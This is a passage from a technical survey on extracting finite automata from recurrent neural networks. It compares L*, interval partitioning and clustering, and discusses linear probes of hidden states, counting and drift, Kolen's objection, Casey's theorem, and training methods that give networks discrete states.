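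Clustering avoids this growth by replacing the cells with clusters of vectors. The most common method, k-means, looks for $k$ centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each vector to its nearest centre. It alternates between assigning vectors to centres and moving each centre to the mean of its vectors. The user has to choose $k$, and setting it to the number of states in the minimal automaton can be wrong. In the parity network, the two "odd" vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, but each is only 1 away from the "even" vector (0, 0), so the best division into two clusters groups (0, 0) with one of the "odd" vectors. If that vector is (0, 1), the extracted automaton never leaves its start state and always outputs "even". With $k = 3$, every vector gets its own cluster, and the automaton is correct.

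Weiss and colleagues tried both methods on the 180 networks they had trained on random automata. For the intervals they used the smallest possible number, two per coordinate, and a limit of 500 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for L\*. Many runs ended with transitions missing, so they also recorded the share of strings for which the automaton had a complete path. For k-means they collected the hidden vectors for 5,000 prefixes, built automata with $k$ = 1, 6, 11 and so on up to 31, and kept the one that best matched the network on a test set. The table shows averages for the ten-state targets, with strings of length 1,000:

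| Network | Units per layer | Agreement, L\* | Agreement, k-means | States, intervals | Strings with a complete path, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50 | 88% | 67% | 77,538 | 31% |
| LSTM | 100 | 99% | 74% | 83,402 | 2% |
| LSTM | 500 | 100% | 89% | 64,720 | 0% |
| GRU | 50 | 92% | 83% | 100,417 | 14% |
| GRU | 100 | 100% | 94% | 103,488 | 6% |
| GRU | 500 | 100% | 98% | 82,378 | 0% |

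When an interval automaton had a complete path for an input, its answer was nearly always right. Weiss and colleagues warn that this accuracy may mean little, because there were so many cells that almost every vector may have had its own. If so, the automaton only records the network's runs.

On five-state targets, k-means automata agreed with the GRUs on 99% to 100% of strings but with the LSTMs on only 79% to 98%. In four of the six LSTM groups, the automata averaged fewer than five states, so the clusters must have merged vectors that the network treats differently. Weiss and colleagues don't explain why the architectures differ. One possible reason is that an LSTM's memory values have no upper limit, so a few large coordinates could dominate the k-means distances even if they have little effect on the output.

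The comparison is somewhat unfair to k-means on the larger targets. For the GRUs with 100 units in the table, the chosen $k$ averaged exactly 31, the largest value allowed, so all ten runs picked it, and more clusters might have done better. But more clusters didn't help with the network for email addresses, where k-means with values of $k$ up to 100 produced an automaton that rejects everything.

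Dave and colleagues' preference for clustering doesn't conflict with these figures, since they scored automata against the target language.

### Reading automaton states off hidden vectors

Extraction can fail because the regions don't exist or because the clustering method misses them. To tell these causes apart, researchers have run a network and the minimal DFA for its target language on the same inputs, labeled each hidden vector with the DFA's current state, and trained classifiers on the labeled vectors.

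Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, did this for about 500 random regular languages with minimal DFAs of up to 14 states. Linear classifiers, which divide the space with flat boundaries, did as well as small neural networks and support vector machines with curved boundaries. But none did very well, and accuracy fell as the DFAs grew.

They got better results by merging DFA states into "superstates". Their algorithm repeatedly merges the two states whose union raises the classifier's accuracy most. Because any merger makes classification easier, they compared their mergers with random ones, and theirs gave a clearly larger improvement. They conclude that networks represent a coarser version of the minimal DFA, one that accepts every string in the language and some others. In one example, a network trained on a language with a six-state DFA appeared to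 treat two of the states as one.

The proof above limits this conclusion. A minimal DFA has no redundant states, so some string is accepted from one of those two states and rejected from the other. A network that had really merged them would therefore give the wrong answer on some string. Either the networks had not fully learned their languages, or they kept the states apart in a way that the classifiers and the two-dimensional plot of the vectors did not show. The first explanation is plausible because Michalenko and colleagues required only that a network reach some threshold of accuracy.

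Besides labelling vectors correctly, a state correspondence must respect transitions. Michalenko and colleagues measure this separately. Their "transitional accuracy" is the share of steps at which the label of the next vector equals the state that the DFA reaches from the label of the current vector, after any mergers, which is the second of the three equations.

A larger study gives a more favourable picture. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, used 59 regular languages, including Tomita grammars 3, 5 and 7, 30 random DFAs and 24 random Moore machines, with up to 12 states each. They trained 24 networks per language, using four types of network (LSTMs, GRUs, and Elman networks with one of two activation functions) in three sizes, with two runs per size. They kept the 1,350 of these 1,416 networks that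 were at least 80% accurate, and collected about 10,000 distinct hidden vectors from each.

Logistic regression, a linear classifier, assigned every vector to the right state in 1,235 networks, or 91%. Linear discriminant analysis, a more restrictive method, did so in 1,003, or 74%. These networks were probably better trained than those of Michalenko and colleagues, because the goal of training was three perfect scores in a row on validation strings.

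Linear separation was easier in this experiment than it sounds. The network's output layer is linear, so accepting and rejecting vectors are already on different sides of a flat boundary if the network classifies them correctly. The informative cases are states with the same output, such as the three rejecting states of Tomita grammar 5.

The other feature is the size of the networks, each of which had at least as many hidden units as its target automaton has transitions. In $d$ dimensions, a hyperplane can split $d + 1$ points into any two groups, unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. If a network's vectors form tight clusters, about one for each transition, linear classifiers could therefore separate the clusters under almost any labelling, even a random one. The result would then be evidence of tight clusters rather than of a layout that reflects the automaton's states. Repeating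 the test with labels shuffled between clusters, or with much smaller networks, would help to decide between these explanations.

### Do clusters find the same states without labels?

Someone extracting an automaton from an unfamiliar network has no labels to train a classifier on. Muškardin and colleagues therefore also clustered the vectors without labels and checked afterwards whether each cluster contained only one DFA state. They scored a cluster by its ambiguity,

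$$-\sum_q p_q \log_n p_q,$$

where $n$ is the number of DFA states and $p_q$ is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to state $q$. The score is 0 if all vectors belong to one state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all states. With four states, a cluster split equally between two of them scores $\log_4 2 = 0.5$. The table gives the average over clusters, weighted by size, and the number of networks in which every cluster was perfect. The figures are from Muškardin's thesis.

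| Method | Average number of clusters | Average ambiguity | Perfect, out of 1,350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (uses labels) | 8 | 0.004 | 1,235 |
| k-means, $k = n$ | 8.5 | 0.395 | 49 |
| k-means, $k = 2n$ | 16 | 0.200 | 209 |
| k-means, $k = 4n$ | 33 | 0.068 | 432 |
| k-means, $k = 8n$ | 67 | 0.018 | 783 |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5 | 99 | 0.050 | 639 |
| Mean shift, narrowest setting | 391 | 0.005 | 1,331 |

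(DBSCAN joins vectors that have enough close neighbours, and mean shift looks for peaks in the density of vectors.)

With as many clusters as states, k-means almost always fails, as it does for the parity network. With eight times as many ($k = 8n$), it succeeds in 58% of networks. Mean shift has the best score, but it found up to 1,448 clusters among about 2,500 vectors. Giving every vector its own cluster would bring the ambiguity to zero for any network, so mean shift's score is weak evidence that states correspond to regions. Muškardin considers k-means with $k = 8n$ the most practical choice, although its ambiguity reached 0.67 in the worst network.

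GRUs gave the clearest clusters. K-means with $k = 8n$ was perfect for at least three quarters of the GRUs. Weiss and colleagues also got much better k-means automata from GRUs than from LSTMs.

An earlier version of the study, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* by Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), suggests why k-means needs so many clusters. They built Elman networks by hand from DFAs, using a construction that gives one cluster for each transition of the DFA, or $n|\Sigma|$ in total, instead of one for each state. The parity network has a similar structure. Its unit $b$ is 1 after the transition from "even" to "odd", and $a$ is 1 after the transition that stays in "odd". The hidden vector therefore encodes both the current state and how the network reached it.

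They then added random noise to the weights of the hand-built networks and retrained them. Among the 95 networks that reached 100% accuracy, k-means was perfect for 90 with $k = 8n$ but for only three with $k = n$. So even networks with nearly ideal clusters have more clusters than the minimal automaton has states. Muškardin and colleagues also found that perfect clusters in ordinary trained networks gave automata with extra states, and that minimising these automata gave the target DFA.

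The labels in all these experiments come from the target language, not from an automaton extracted from the network. By the proof above, a network that makes mistakes has no exact map to the target's DFA, so its vectors should look more ambiguous. Accuracy and ambiguity were indeed negatively correlated (−0.80) across the networks trained on regular languages. A poor score can therefore mean that the network has clear regions for a different automaton.

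The results were different for 600 networks trained on context-free languages, such as nested brackets. A pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack for unfinished brackets, can recognise these languages. Muškardin and colleagues labelled each vector with the state of the automaton's finite part, either alone or together with the height of the stack or its top symbol. When the label was the finite part's state alone, logistic regression was perfect in only 43 networks. The average ambiguity of k-means with $k = 8n$ was between 0.23 and 0.25 for all three kinds of label, and higher accuracy was no longer associated with lower ambiguity. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that clustering isn't a reliable way to simplify networks used for tasks like natural language processing.

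### How regions form during training

A network could give all the right outputs without its hidden-state vectors forming clusters, so the clusters need an explanation. To look for one, van Rossem and Saxe trained a network on parity and extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data. They treated vectors within a small distance of each other as the same state.

At first the automaton had few states and random outputs, because the network's initial weights were small. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string, as if the network were memorising the answers. When the error on the training strings reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every transition led to an existing state, which made the automaton finite. At the same moment, the error on test strings of all lengths fell.

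Their theory considers two strings whose hidden vectors are close together. Let $d$ be the distance between the vectors. After each continuation that appears in the training data, the network makes a prediction, and the predictions for the two strings may differ. Let $s$ be the average squared difference between them divided by $d^2$, so $s$ measures how strongly the predictions respond to the gap between the vectors. If gradient descent can adjust the vectors and the predictions freely, the quantity

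$$d^2 - \frac{N \tau_y}{\tau_h}\, s$$

stays constant during training. Here $N$ is the number of continuations, and $1/\tau_h$ and $1/\tau_y$ are the effective learning rates of the vectors and the predictions.

If both strings require the same output after every continuation, training has to make their predictions equal. It can do this by bringing the vectors together ($d = 0$) or by making the predictions independent of the gap between them ($s = 0$). If the constant is positive, $d$ can't reach zero, so the vectors stay apart and $s$ goes to zero. If it is negative, $s$ can't reach zero, so the vectors merge. Two strings that require different outputs after some continuation always stay apart.

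To predict which pairs merge, van Rossem and Saxe assume that each step through the untrained network shrinks distances by a factor $G < 1$. Two strings that agree on all later outputs then merge if

$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n - m},$$

where $m$ is the length of the shorter string, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation and $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. With $G = 1/2$, each additional symbol in the shorter string doubles the right-hand side. Long strings should therefore merge more easily than short ones, and mergers should require enough data and small enough initial weights.

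The experiments mostly confirm this. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every later output, and mergers began only above a certain string length. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the initial weights and the amount of training data, accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from 50% to 100% at a sharp boundary. They got similar results with another activation function and with tasks based on random automata. But many pairs that met the condition never merged, perhaps because their vectors never came close enough for the theory to apply. Short strings and some long ones keep their own vectors, which is another source of superfluous clusters.

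In its basic form, the theory doesn't explain the tree phase, because two agreeing vectors only move closer. In an extended version, the vectors can learn at different speeds, so they may move apart before they merge. Van Rossem and Saxe observed this initial separation in the network too, more often for pairs whose learning speeds differed more. Both versions leave out noise, regularisation and interactions among more than two vectors.

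Merging also explains how a network trained on strings of up to ten symbols can be right about strings of 10,000. Van Rossem and Saxe write that a finite learned automaton must be correct if the training data include every string whose length is at most the number of states in the task automaton. This condition seems too weak. The parity automaton has two states, and a learned automaton could be right on all strings of up to two symbols but answer 0 on every longer string.

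A stronger condition is enough for parity. Suppose each state of the learned automaton can be reached by a string $u$ of at most nine symbols, and the network is right on all training strings. For any state and any symbol $x$, both $u$ and $ux$ are then training strings, so the outputs before and after the transition are correct. The output therefore changes on every 1 and never on a 0. Mapping each state to its output gives a state correspondence with the two-state automaton, and the learned automaton is correct on strings of every length.

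This proof is about the automaton, and it applies to the network only if vectors that count as the same state lead to the same outputs on all later inputs. Vectors that are merely close could drift apart later, which was Kolen's objection to clustering in general. The tests on strings of 10,000 symbols suggest that this didn't happen here.

### Changing the hidden state

The experiments above all use hidden vectors that networks reached by reading strings, so they don't show what happens at other vectors. One could test this by changing the hidden vector in the middle of a string and checking whether the automaton predicts the network's later outputs.

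Swapping whole hidden-state vectors tests only output fidelity. Suppose we replace the network's vector after $u$ with its vector after $v$ and continue with $z$. The network then gives exactly its output on $vz$, so the automaton predicts the result if it is right about $vz$.

Testing whether states correspond to regions requires vectors that no string produces, such as the centre of a cluster, a point between two vectors with the same label, or a vector moved just across a classifier's boundary. The parity network passes the first test. The mean of its two "odd" vectors is (1/2, 1/2), which has a sum of 1 and behaves as "odd" from then on. The network that counts 1s on a single unit fails, because the mean of the even counts 0 and 2 is 1, which is odd. Both networks have perfect outputs and an exact state correspondence, so they can be distinguished only by a test of this kind or by inspecting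 their weights.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus came close to such a test when they inserted autoencoders into their game-playing networks. If a network still plays as before, the information lost in the discrete code wasn't needed for play. But where they had to train the combined network further, good play is evidence only about the retrained network.

Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, intervened on hidden representations to find out how networks store sequences. Their interventions indicate that larger networks have linear representations, whereas the smallest rely only on magnitudes. A linear classifier might therefore find no clear regions in one of the smallest networks, even if the network's outputs match an automaton perfectly.

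## When does a network have no faithful finite automaton, and can training give it one?

Every network run on a computer has a faithful finite automaton, because its hidden state can take only finitely many values. But as the first section showed, there can be $2^{1600}$ of these values, far too many for the automaton to be useful, so we need a much smaller automaton, if one exists. The number of states an automaton needs to match the network on all strings up to length $n$ may grow with $n$. If it soon stops growing, L* has a chance of finishing. It can keep growing because the network counts, or because its hidden state drifts slowly from one region to another.

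### Networks that count

An LSTM updates each number in its memory vector by

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde c_t,$$

where the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and the candidate $\tilde c_t$ lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are close to 1, and the candidate is close to +1 for the symbol $a$ and −1 for $b$, then $c_t$ is roughly the number of $a$s minus the number of $b$s. It has no upper limit. A GRU takes a weighted average of the old value and the candidate, so its numbers stay between −1 and 1.

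The language $a^n b^n$, which contains the strings of $n$ $a$s followed by $n$ $b$s, is a common test of counting. No DFA accepts this language, because each number of $a$s needs its own state. A DFA that accepts only the strings with $n \le N$, and all of them, needs $2N + 2$ states: $N + 1$ for the number of $a$s so far, $N$ for the number of $b$s still missing once the $b$s have begun, and one for failure.

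Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM with two layers of 50 units to predict the next symbol, using only strings from this language. They treated a string as accepted if the network gave a probability of at least 0.1 to each of its symbols and to the end of the string. L* produced increasingly large DFAs, reaching $n = 20$, which takes 42 states, before the 400-second limit. The teacher found each counterexample in under five seconds, but L* took 46, 54 and 63 seconds to build its last three hypotheses.

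This orderly growth looks different from what happens when a network has learned a regular language badly. The successive DFAs for $a^n b^n$ were right for larger and larger $n$, while the much larger DFA for the email network gave answers close to random. However, the training strings had an average length of 50, or $n = 25$, and L* ran out of time before it got past the lengths the network had seen, so the experiment doesn't show how far this LSTM can count.

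A trained counter is unlikely to be exact, because a gate never quite reaches 1. Suppose $f_t$ is always 0.999, everything else is perfect, and the network accepts if $c$ ends between −1/2 and 1/2. After $a^n b^n$ the memory value is

$$-\frac{(1 - f^n)^2}{1 - f}$$

instead of 0. This is close enough up to $n = 22$. At $n = 23$ it is −0.52, so the network rejects $a^{23} b^{23}$, and it accepts $a^{23} b^{22}$, for which the value is 0.48.

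Finite precision sets a much higher limit. A 32-bit floating-point number can increase in steps of 1 only up to $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million. A perfect LSTM counter on a computer would therefore have a finite automaton, with about 33.6 million states.

Networks whose activations stay within fixed limits can count too. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe recurrent networks that learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages through how their activations change over time. For example, a unit could start at 1, halve its distance from 1/2 on each $a$ and double it on each $b$, returning to 1 after equal numbers of $a$s and $b$s. With 32-bit numbers this works only up to 23 $a$s, far fewer than counting by adding allows, because the next halving rounds to exactly 1/2.

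### Hidden states that drift

Consider the language of strings that begin with 0. A network for it has to store one bit and then ignore all later symbols. Suppose it has a single hidden unit $h$, which the first symbol sets to 0.9 if it is 0 and to −0.9 if it is 1. The network accepts if $h > 0$. Each later symbol changes $h$ to

$$\tanh(w h + 0.05),$$

where the 0.05 stands for a small error left over from training. The table shows what happens to a string that begins with 1, for two values of the weight $w$:

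| Later symbols read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 12 | very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ with $w = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.94 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| $h$ with $w = 1$ | −0.90 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.34 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

With $w = 2$, the update sends every value below −1/2 to below −0.73 and every value above 1/2 to above 0.78. Each value therefore stays in its region, even with an error of up to 0.2 at every step. With $w = 1$, strings that begin with 0 also end up at 0.50, so the network eventually loses the bit. It is right on all strings of up to 12 symbols but wrongly accepts every longer string that begins with 1. Similar drift may explain why the grammar 4 network in the first section was right up to length 15 and nearly always wrong at length 200.

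The drifting network still has an exact finite automaton. It needs 14 states instead of three because each of the 12 steps before the output changes requires its own rejecting state. A slower drift would require more states. L* would find this automaton if the teacher supplied long enough counterexamples, but most of its states would only describe how the stored bit decays.

If the update contracts everywhere, pulling all vectors together, the network can't store the first symbol indefinitely. Paaßen and colleagues explain that such a network behaves almost like a definite memory machine, an automaton whose output depends only on a fixed number of recent symbols. The update with $w = 2$ can store the first symbol because it contracts within each region and pushes values apart near the boundary between them.

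*DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network) turns this into a general condition. It assigns each automaton state a region of hidden vectors, and no two regions overlap. For every state and symbol, the update must send the whole region into the region of the next state. The start vector must lie in the start state's region, and the outputs must be correct throughout each region (for a Moore machine) or for each region and symbol (for a Mealy machine). This condition is stronger than the state correspondence in the previous section because the regions can also contain vectors that no string reaches, so it can guarantee correct behaviour after small errors.

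### Kolen's objection

Kolen argues in *Fool's Gold* that dividing a network's hidden states into regions can produce an automaton that the network doesn't implement. Two hidden vectors belong to the same automaton state only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs, and closeness doesn't guarantee this.

Kolen's main example is a network with three tanh units and no input that outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. The points first lay on both sides of the output boundary at the seventh step, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole range of the network's activity. However small the regions are, such a network eventually scatters the vectors in each one. The result looks like a nondeterministic machine with few states, although the network is deterministic. Kolen thinks it is probably intractable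 to tell the two apart.

A simpler system of this kind doubles a number $x$ between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part. If it outputs 0 when $x < 1/2$ and 1 otherwise, its outputs are the binary digits of the starting number. Starting from 1/3, it alternates between 1/3 and 2/3, and a two-state automaton reproduces its outputs exactly. No finite automaton can do this if the starting number's binary digits never settle into a repeating pattern. So whether an automaton exists can depend on the start vector as well as the update. Even from 1/3, the match with the two-state automaton fails when the system runs on 32-bit numbers, because the rounding error doubles at each step and breaks the pattern after about 25 steps.

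Kolen also argues that the observer's choice of regions can determine how complex a system appears. In one example, an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and, at regular intervals, writes "r" if the dot is to the right of a dividing line and "l" if it is to the left. Each turn gives a run of $r$s and a run of $l$s whose lengths differ by at most one. Over wheels of all speeds, these runs form a context-free language. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the same wheels produce a language that isn't even context-free.

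This example is only a limited objection to extracting automata. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences with two regions and at most seven with three, and any finite set of sentences is regular. The more complex languages appear only when Kolen combines infinitely many wheels. A trained network, unlike the wheel, has its own output function, so an observer who uses it doesn't have to choose any regions.

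Kolen adds that none of this matters to someone who trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then throws the network away. He objects to treating the automaton as an explanation of the network.

### Casey's theorem and its limits

*Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines* contrasts Kolen's criticism with a later result by Casey. In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (1996), Casey proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the minimal automaton. If the computation tolerates noise, each automaton state has its own closed region of hidden vectors with a nonempty interior, and these regions don't overlap.

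A short argument shows why tolerance to noise matters. Suppose that changing each coordinate of a reachable hidden vector by up to $\varepsilon$ never changes any later output. Take two strings $u$ and $v$ that are not equivalent, so that some $z$ leads to different outputs on $uz$ and $vz$. If a vector were within $\varepsilon$ of both $h(u)$ and $h(v)$, then reading $z$ from it would have to give both outputs, which is impossible. The boxes of width $2\varepsilon$ around $h(u)$ and $h(v)$ therefore can't overlap. If all hidden vectors have $d$ coordinates between −1 and 1, there is room for at most

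$$\left(\frac{1 + \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^d$$

such boxes, so the minimal automaton is finite.

This bound can still be enormous. With one unit and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it allows six states, but with 50 units and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it allows about $10^{52}$. Tolerance to noise therefore guarantees that a finite automaton exists, but it may have too many states for L* to extract.

The argument also needs the hidden vectors to be bounded, and an LSTM's memory is not. A perfect counter has infinitely many states, even though it tolerates any single error smaller than 1/2. Errors at every step add up, however, so with an error of 0.01 per step, the counter may be wrong after 50 symbols.

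Casey's original paper also concluded that networks with noise in their state can perform only finite-state computations. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, reported that the proof of this corollary was technically incorrect and corrected it.

The kind of noise matters too. Maass and Sontag show that networks whose units are subject to Gaussian noise can't even recognise the language of strings that begin with 0. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so on a long enough string it pushes the stored bit across the boundary. In the example with $w = 2$, though, a single push would have to be about 0.9, which has a probability of about 1 in $10^{19}$ per step if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The result rules out perfect recognition of arbitrarily long strings, but it hardly matters for any string a real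 network will read.

Kolen's objection doesn't hold for networks that tolerate noise, because Casey's theorem shows that their automaton states do correspond to regions of state space. The theorem doesn't show that a given trained network tolerates noise, and Kolen's three-unit network clearly doesn't. It also doesn't guarantee that a clustering method will find the right regions where they exist.

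### Learning from outputs alone

L* avoids Kolen's objection in a different way, by separating two strings only when some continuation leads to different outputs. Kolen says extraction should respect this definition of a state. Weiss and colleagues divide the hidden states into cells only to help the teacher find counterexamples, so a bad division can't create a state that the network's outputs don't require.

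The observer still makes some choices that affect the result. For the $a^n b^n$ network, Weiss and colleagues had to choose a probability threshold, which determines which strings are accepted. The size of the automaton can also depend on the time limit and on how the teacher searches for counterexamples. For example, someone who saw only the five-state automaton from Muškardin's grammar 3 network would believe that the network had learned the grammar exactly.

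Learning an automaton from a network's outputs also doesn't show how the network produces them. It therefore answers Kolen's worry that the automaton's states may be illusory, but the automaton may still be a poor description of the network's internal computation.

### What each architecture can do with limited precision

Sometimes the architecture alone determines whether a network can have an infinite automaton. With unlimited precision, even simple recurrent networks can simulate any program, as the section on checking explained. With limited precision, the architectures differ. Dave and colleagues cite Merrill (2019), who showed that simple recurrent networks and GRUs with finite precision and limited computing time recognise only regular languages. They also cite Merrill and colleagues (2020), who classify networks by how much memory they use on a string of length $n$. Memory use stays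 constant for simple recurrent networks and GRUs but grows in proportion to $\log n$ for LSTMs, which can therefore also act as counter machines.

We can see where these growth rates come from by assuming that every squashing function is at one of its limits, so that gates are exactly 0 or 1 and tanh gives −1, 0 or 1. If the start vector is zero, each unit of a simple recurrent network or GRU then has only three possible values, so a layer of $d$ units has at most $3^d$ hidden vectors, however long the string is. A number in an LSTM's memory can drop back to 0 at any time, but its size grows by at most 1 per symbol, so after $n$ symbols it is a whole number between $-n$ and $n$. The memory vector then has at most $(2n + 1)^d$ values, which take about $d \log_2(2n + 1)$ bits to store.

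An LSTM of this idealised kind can therefore count but can't store a growing stack. To check nested brackets of two types, a network must remember the type of each open bracket. At depth $n$ there are $2^n$ possible sequences of types, which for large enough $n$ is more than the number of available hidden vectors. A network with 50 units reaches this limit only at a depth of several hundred, so tests on short strings wouldn't reveal it.

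The same caution applies to the bound for GRUs, since $3^{50}$ is about $7 \times 10^{23}$. Trained networks also use values between the limits, as in the counter that halves a distance. The theory is therefore a good guide to how the number of states can grow on very long strings, but if L* stops at 20, a GRU that counts to 20 and then fails can look the same as an LSTM that counts correctly. In Weiss and colleagues' experiment on balanced parentheses, both kinds of network yielded automata that were correct up to nesting depth 8.

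### Building an automaton into the weights

A designer can avoid both counting and drift by choosing the weights directly. Dave and colleagues quote a theorem by Mali and colleagues that a second-order network with $n + 1$ sigmoid units and limited precision can simulate any $n$-state DFA, taking one step per symbol. They add that this construction is provably stable.

A simple construction of this kind uses one unit per state. The unit for the current state is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. If the symbol $k$ leads from state $j$ to state $i$, the weight $W_{ijk}$ is a large number $H$, and all other weights between state units are 0. Each state unit has a bias of $-H/2$, and another unit indicates whether the current state is accepting.

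In the parity automaton, exactly one state leads to each state on each symbol. At every step, each state unit therefore takes the value

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-H(x - 1/2)}},$$

where $x$ is the previous value of the unit for the state that leads to it. With $H = 8$, the values settle at 0.979 and 0.021, and small errors shrink at each step. With $H = 3$, both values approach 1/2. After ten symbols they are only 0.52 and 0.48, so the network has almost lost its state. The change happens at $H = 4$, where the curve's slope at 1/2 reaches 1. Larger automata may need a larger $H$, because when many states lead to the same one, the small values of the inactive units add up.

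The guarantee is strong because the network follows the automaton on strings of any length. The main drawback is the number of weights, about $n^2$ for each input symbol. For the seven-state automaton for nested parentheses with 28 symbols, eight units would need $8 \cdot 8 \cdot 28 = 1{,}792$ second-order weights. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* mentions a more general result by Šíma, who showed how to convert networks of on-off threshold units into stable networks with sigmoid-like units.

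The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Experiments by Dave and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. On bracket languages, the accuracy of DFAs extracted from one kind of second-order network varied by only 0.5% to 3% (standard deviation) between random starting points, with either L* or clustering. For GRUs and the other second-order architecture, the accuracy of DFAs from L* often varied by 16% to 22%. The small variation for the first architecture is evidence that training produced similar networks each time, but they scored the DFAs against the target language, so the results don't show directly that the DFAs matched the networks.

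### Training a network to have discrete states

Adding noise during training can encourage stable regions. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added a small amount of noise to the activation function. The recurrent units tended to saturate, moving close to their highest or lowest values, where noise in their input has little effect. The hidden vectors then formed clusters that resembled the states of a finite automaton. This fits Casey's theorem, because noise raises the training loss of networks that aren't robust to it. But training with noise doesn't guarantee that the network will behave like the automaton on strings unlike those in training.

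A more direct approach is to replace each hidden vector with one from a finite set. Kolen discusses a method by Zeng and colleagues that computes the state with a step function and uses a smooth function only for training. He points out that tractable algorithms for learning finite automata, such as Angluin's, already existed.

Das and Mozer's system, DOLCE, combines a recurrent network with clustering during training. They assumed that the true state belongs to a finite set and that inaccurate weights add noise to it. DOLCE estimates the true state, which stops small errors from building up. Later "state-regularised" networks similarly move each new hidden vector towards one of a fixed number of learned centres. Koul and colleagues used autoencoders to do something comparable for game-playing networks, but only after the original training.

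In *Learning minimal automata with recurrent neural networks*, Aichernig, König and colleagues (2024) designed a network from which one can read a Mealy machine directly. The network passes a vector $s_t$ from step to step, with one component for each of $k$ possible states. During training, the components are positive and sum to 1, like probabilities. The network computes the output and the next state from the input symbol and the previous state vector, which gives it the form of a Mealy machine.

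The training objective combines the error in the predicted outputs with a penalty for uncertainty about the state, which is $-\ln(\max_i s_{t,i})$ multiplied by a small constant. Before scaling, the penalty is 0 if one component of $s_t$ is 1, about 0.11 if the largest component is 0.9, and 0.69 if two components are both 0.5. To extract the automaton, Aichernig and colleagues set the largest component to 1 and the others to 0 after every step. Training stops when the network predicts all the training data correctly with its state set this way.

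With this rounding, the network can have at most $k$ states, and its state cannot drift. Running every symbol from every state would give its complete transition table, in only 50 steps for five states and ten symbols. Checking the automaton against the network is then easy, whereas for ordinary networks the problem is undecidable in general. Aichernig and colleagues instead recorded only the transitions that occurred in the training data, so their automata can have gaps. The guarantee applies only to the rounded network, and the state of the version with probabilities can still drift.

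The user doesn't need to know the right $k$ in advance. Aichernig and colleagues arranged the training sequences in a tree, where sequences with a common beginning share a path, and used its number of nodes as the first $k$. They trained a network, extracted its automaton, minimised it, and trained a new network with $k$ set to the smaller number of states. They repeated this until the number stopped falling.

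They tested the method on three Bluetooth Low Energy chips, using ten kinds of input message, such as connection requests. L* had already learned a Mealy machine for each chip, which served as the correct answer. The table shows the results of ten runs for each kind of training data, either the sequences that L* had used or random ones:

| Chip | Correct states | Training data | Correct automaton | Right size, wrong transitions | Too many states | No result | Average time |
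|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYBLE-416045-02 | 3 | from L* | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 minutes |
| CYBLE-416045-02 | 3 | random | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 25 minutes |
| CC2650 | 5 | from L* | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 57 minutes |
| CC2650 | 5 | random | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 hours |
| nRF52832 | 5 | from L* | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 minutes |
| nRF52832 | 5 | random | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 hours |

The nine oversized automata for the CC2650 had six or seven states and agreed with all the training data, which contained no sequence that would have ruled them out. When Aichernig and colleagues used their full budget of ten trainings per round and kept the smallest automaton, seven of ten runs produced the correct automaton, one produced an automaton with six states, and two gave no result. The average time rose to 3 hours and 41 minutes.

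Much of the running time comes from starting with a very large $k$. For random data from the nRF52832, the tree had about 14,000 nodes on average, although the answer has five states. Starting one of these runs with $k = 100$ reduced its time from almost three hours to 11 minutes.

This method therefore guarantees a finite automaton that fits the training data, but the automaton may not match the system that produced the data. The method also doesn't help explain an existing network, because it trains a new one. In these experiments the network was used to learn an automaton from recordings, and L* can do that better when the system can be queried.

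### Starting from a learned automaton

The opposite approach is to learn an automaton first and use it to set a network's starting weights. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, do this for state-space models, a family of recurrent models that includes the language-model architecture Mamba. They use the basic linear form

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t,$$

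where $x_t$ is the hidden state, $u_t$ encodes the input, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are matrices.

They prove that such a model can reproduce any Moore machine exactly. The hidden state has one component per automaton state, with a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere. $A$ leaves the hidden state unchanged, and $B$ subtracts 1 from the old state's component and adds 1 to the new state's. $C$ maps the hidden state to the automaton's output. Since the next state depends on the current state and symbol together, $u_t$ must encode the pair, not just the symbol.

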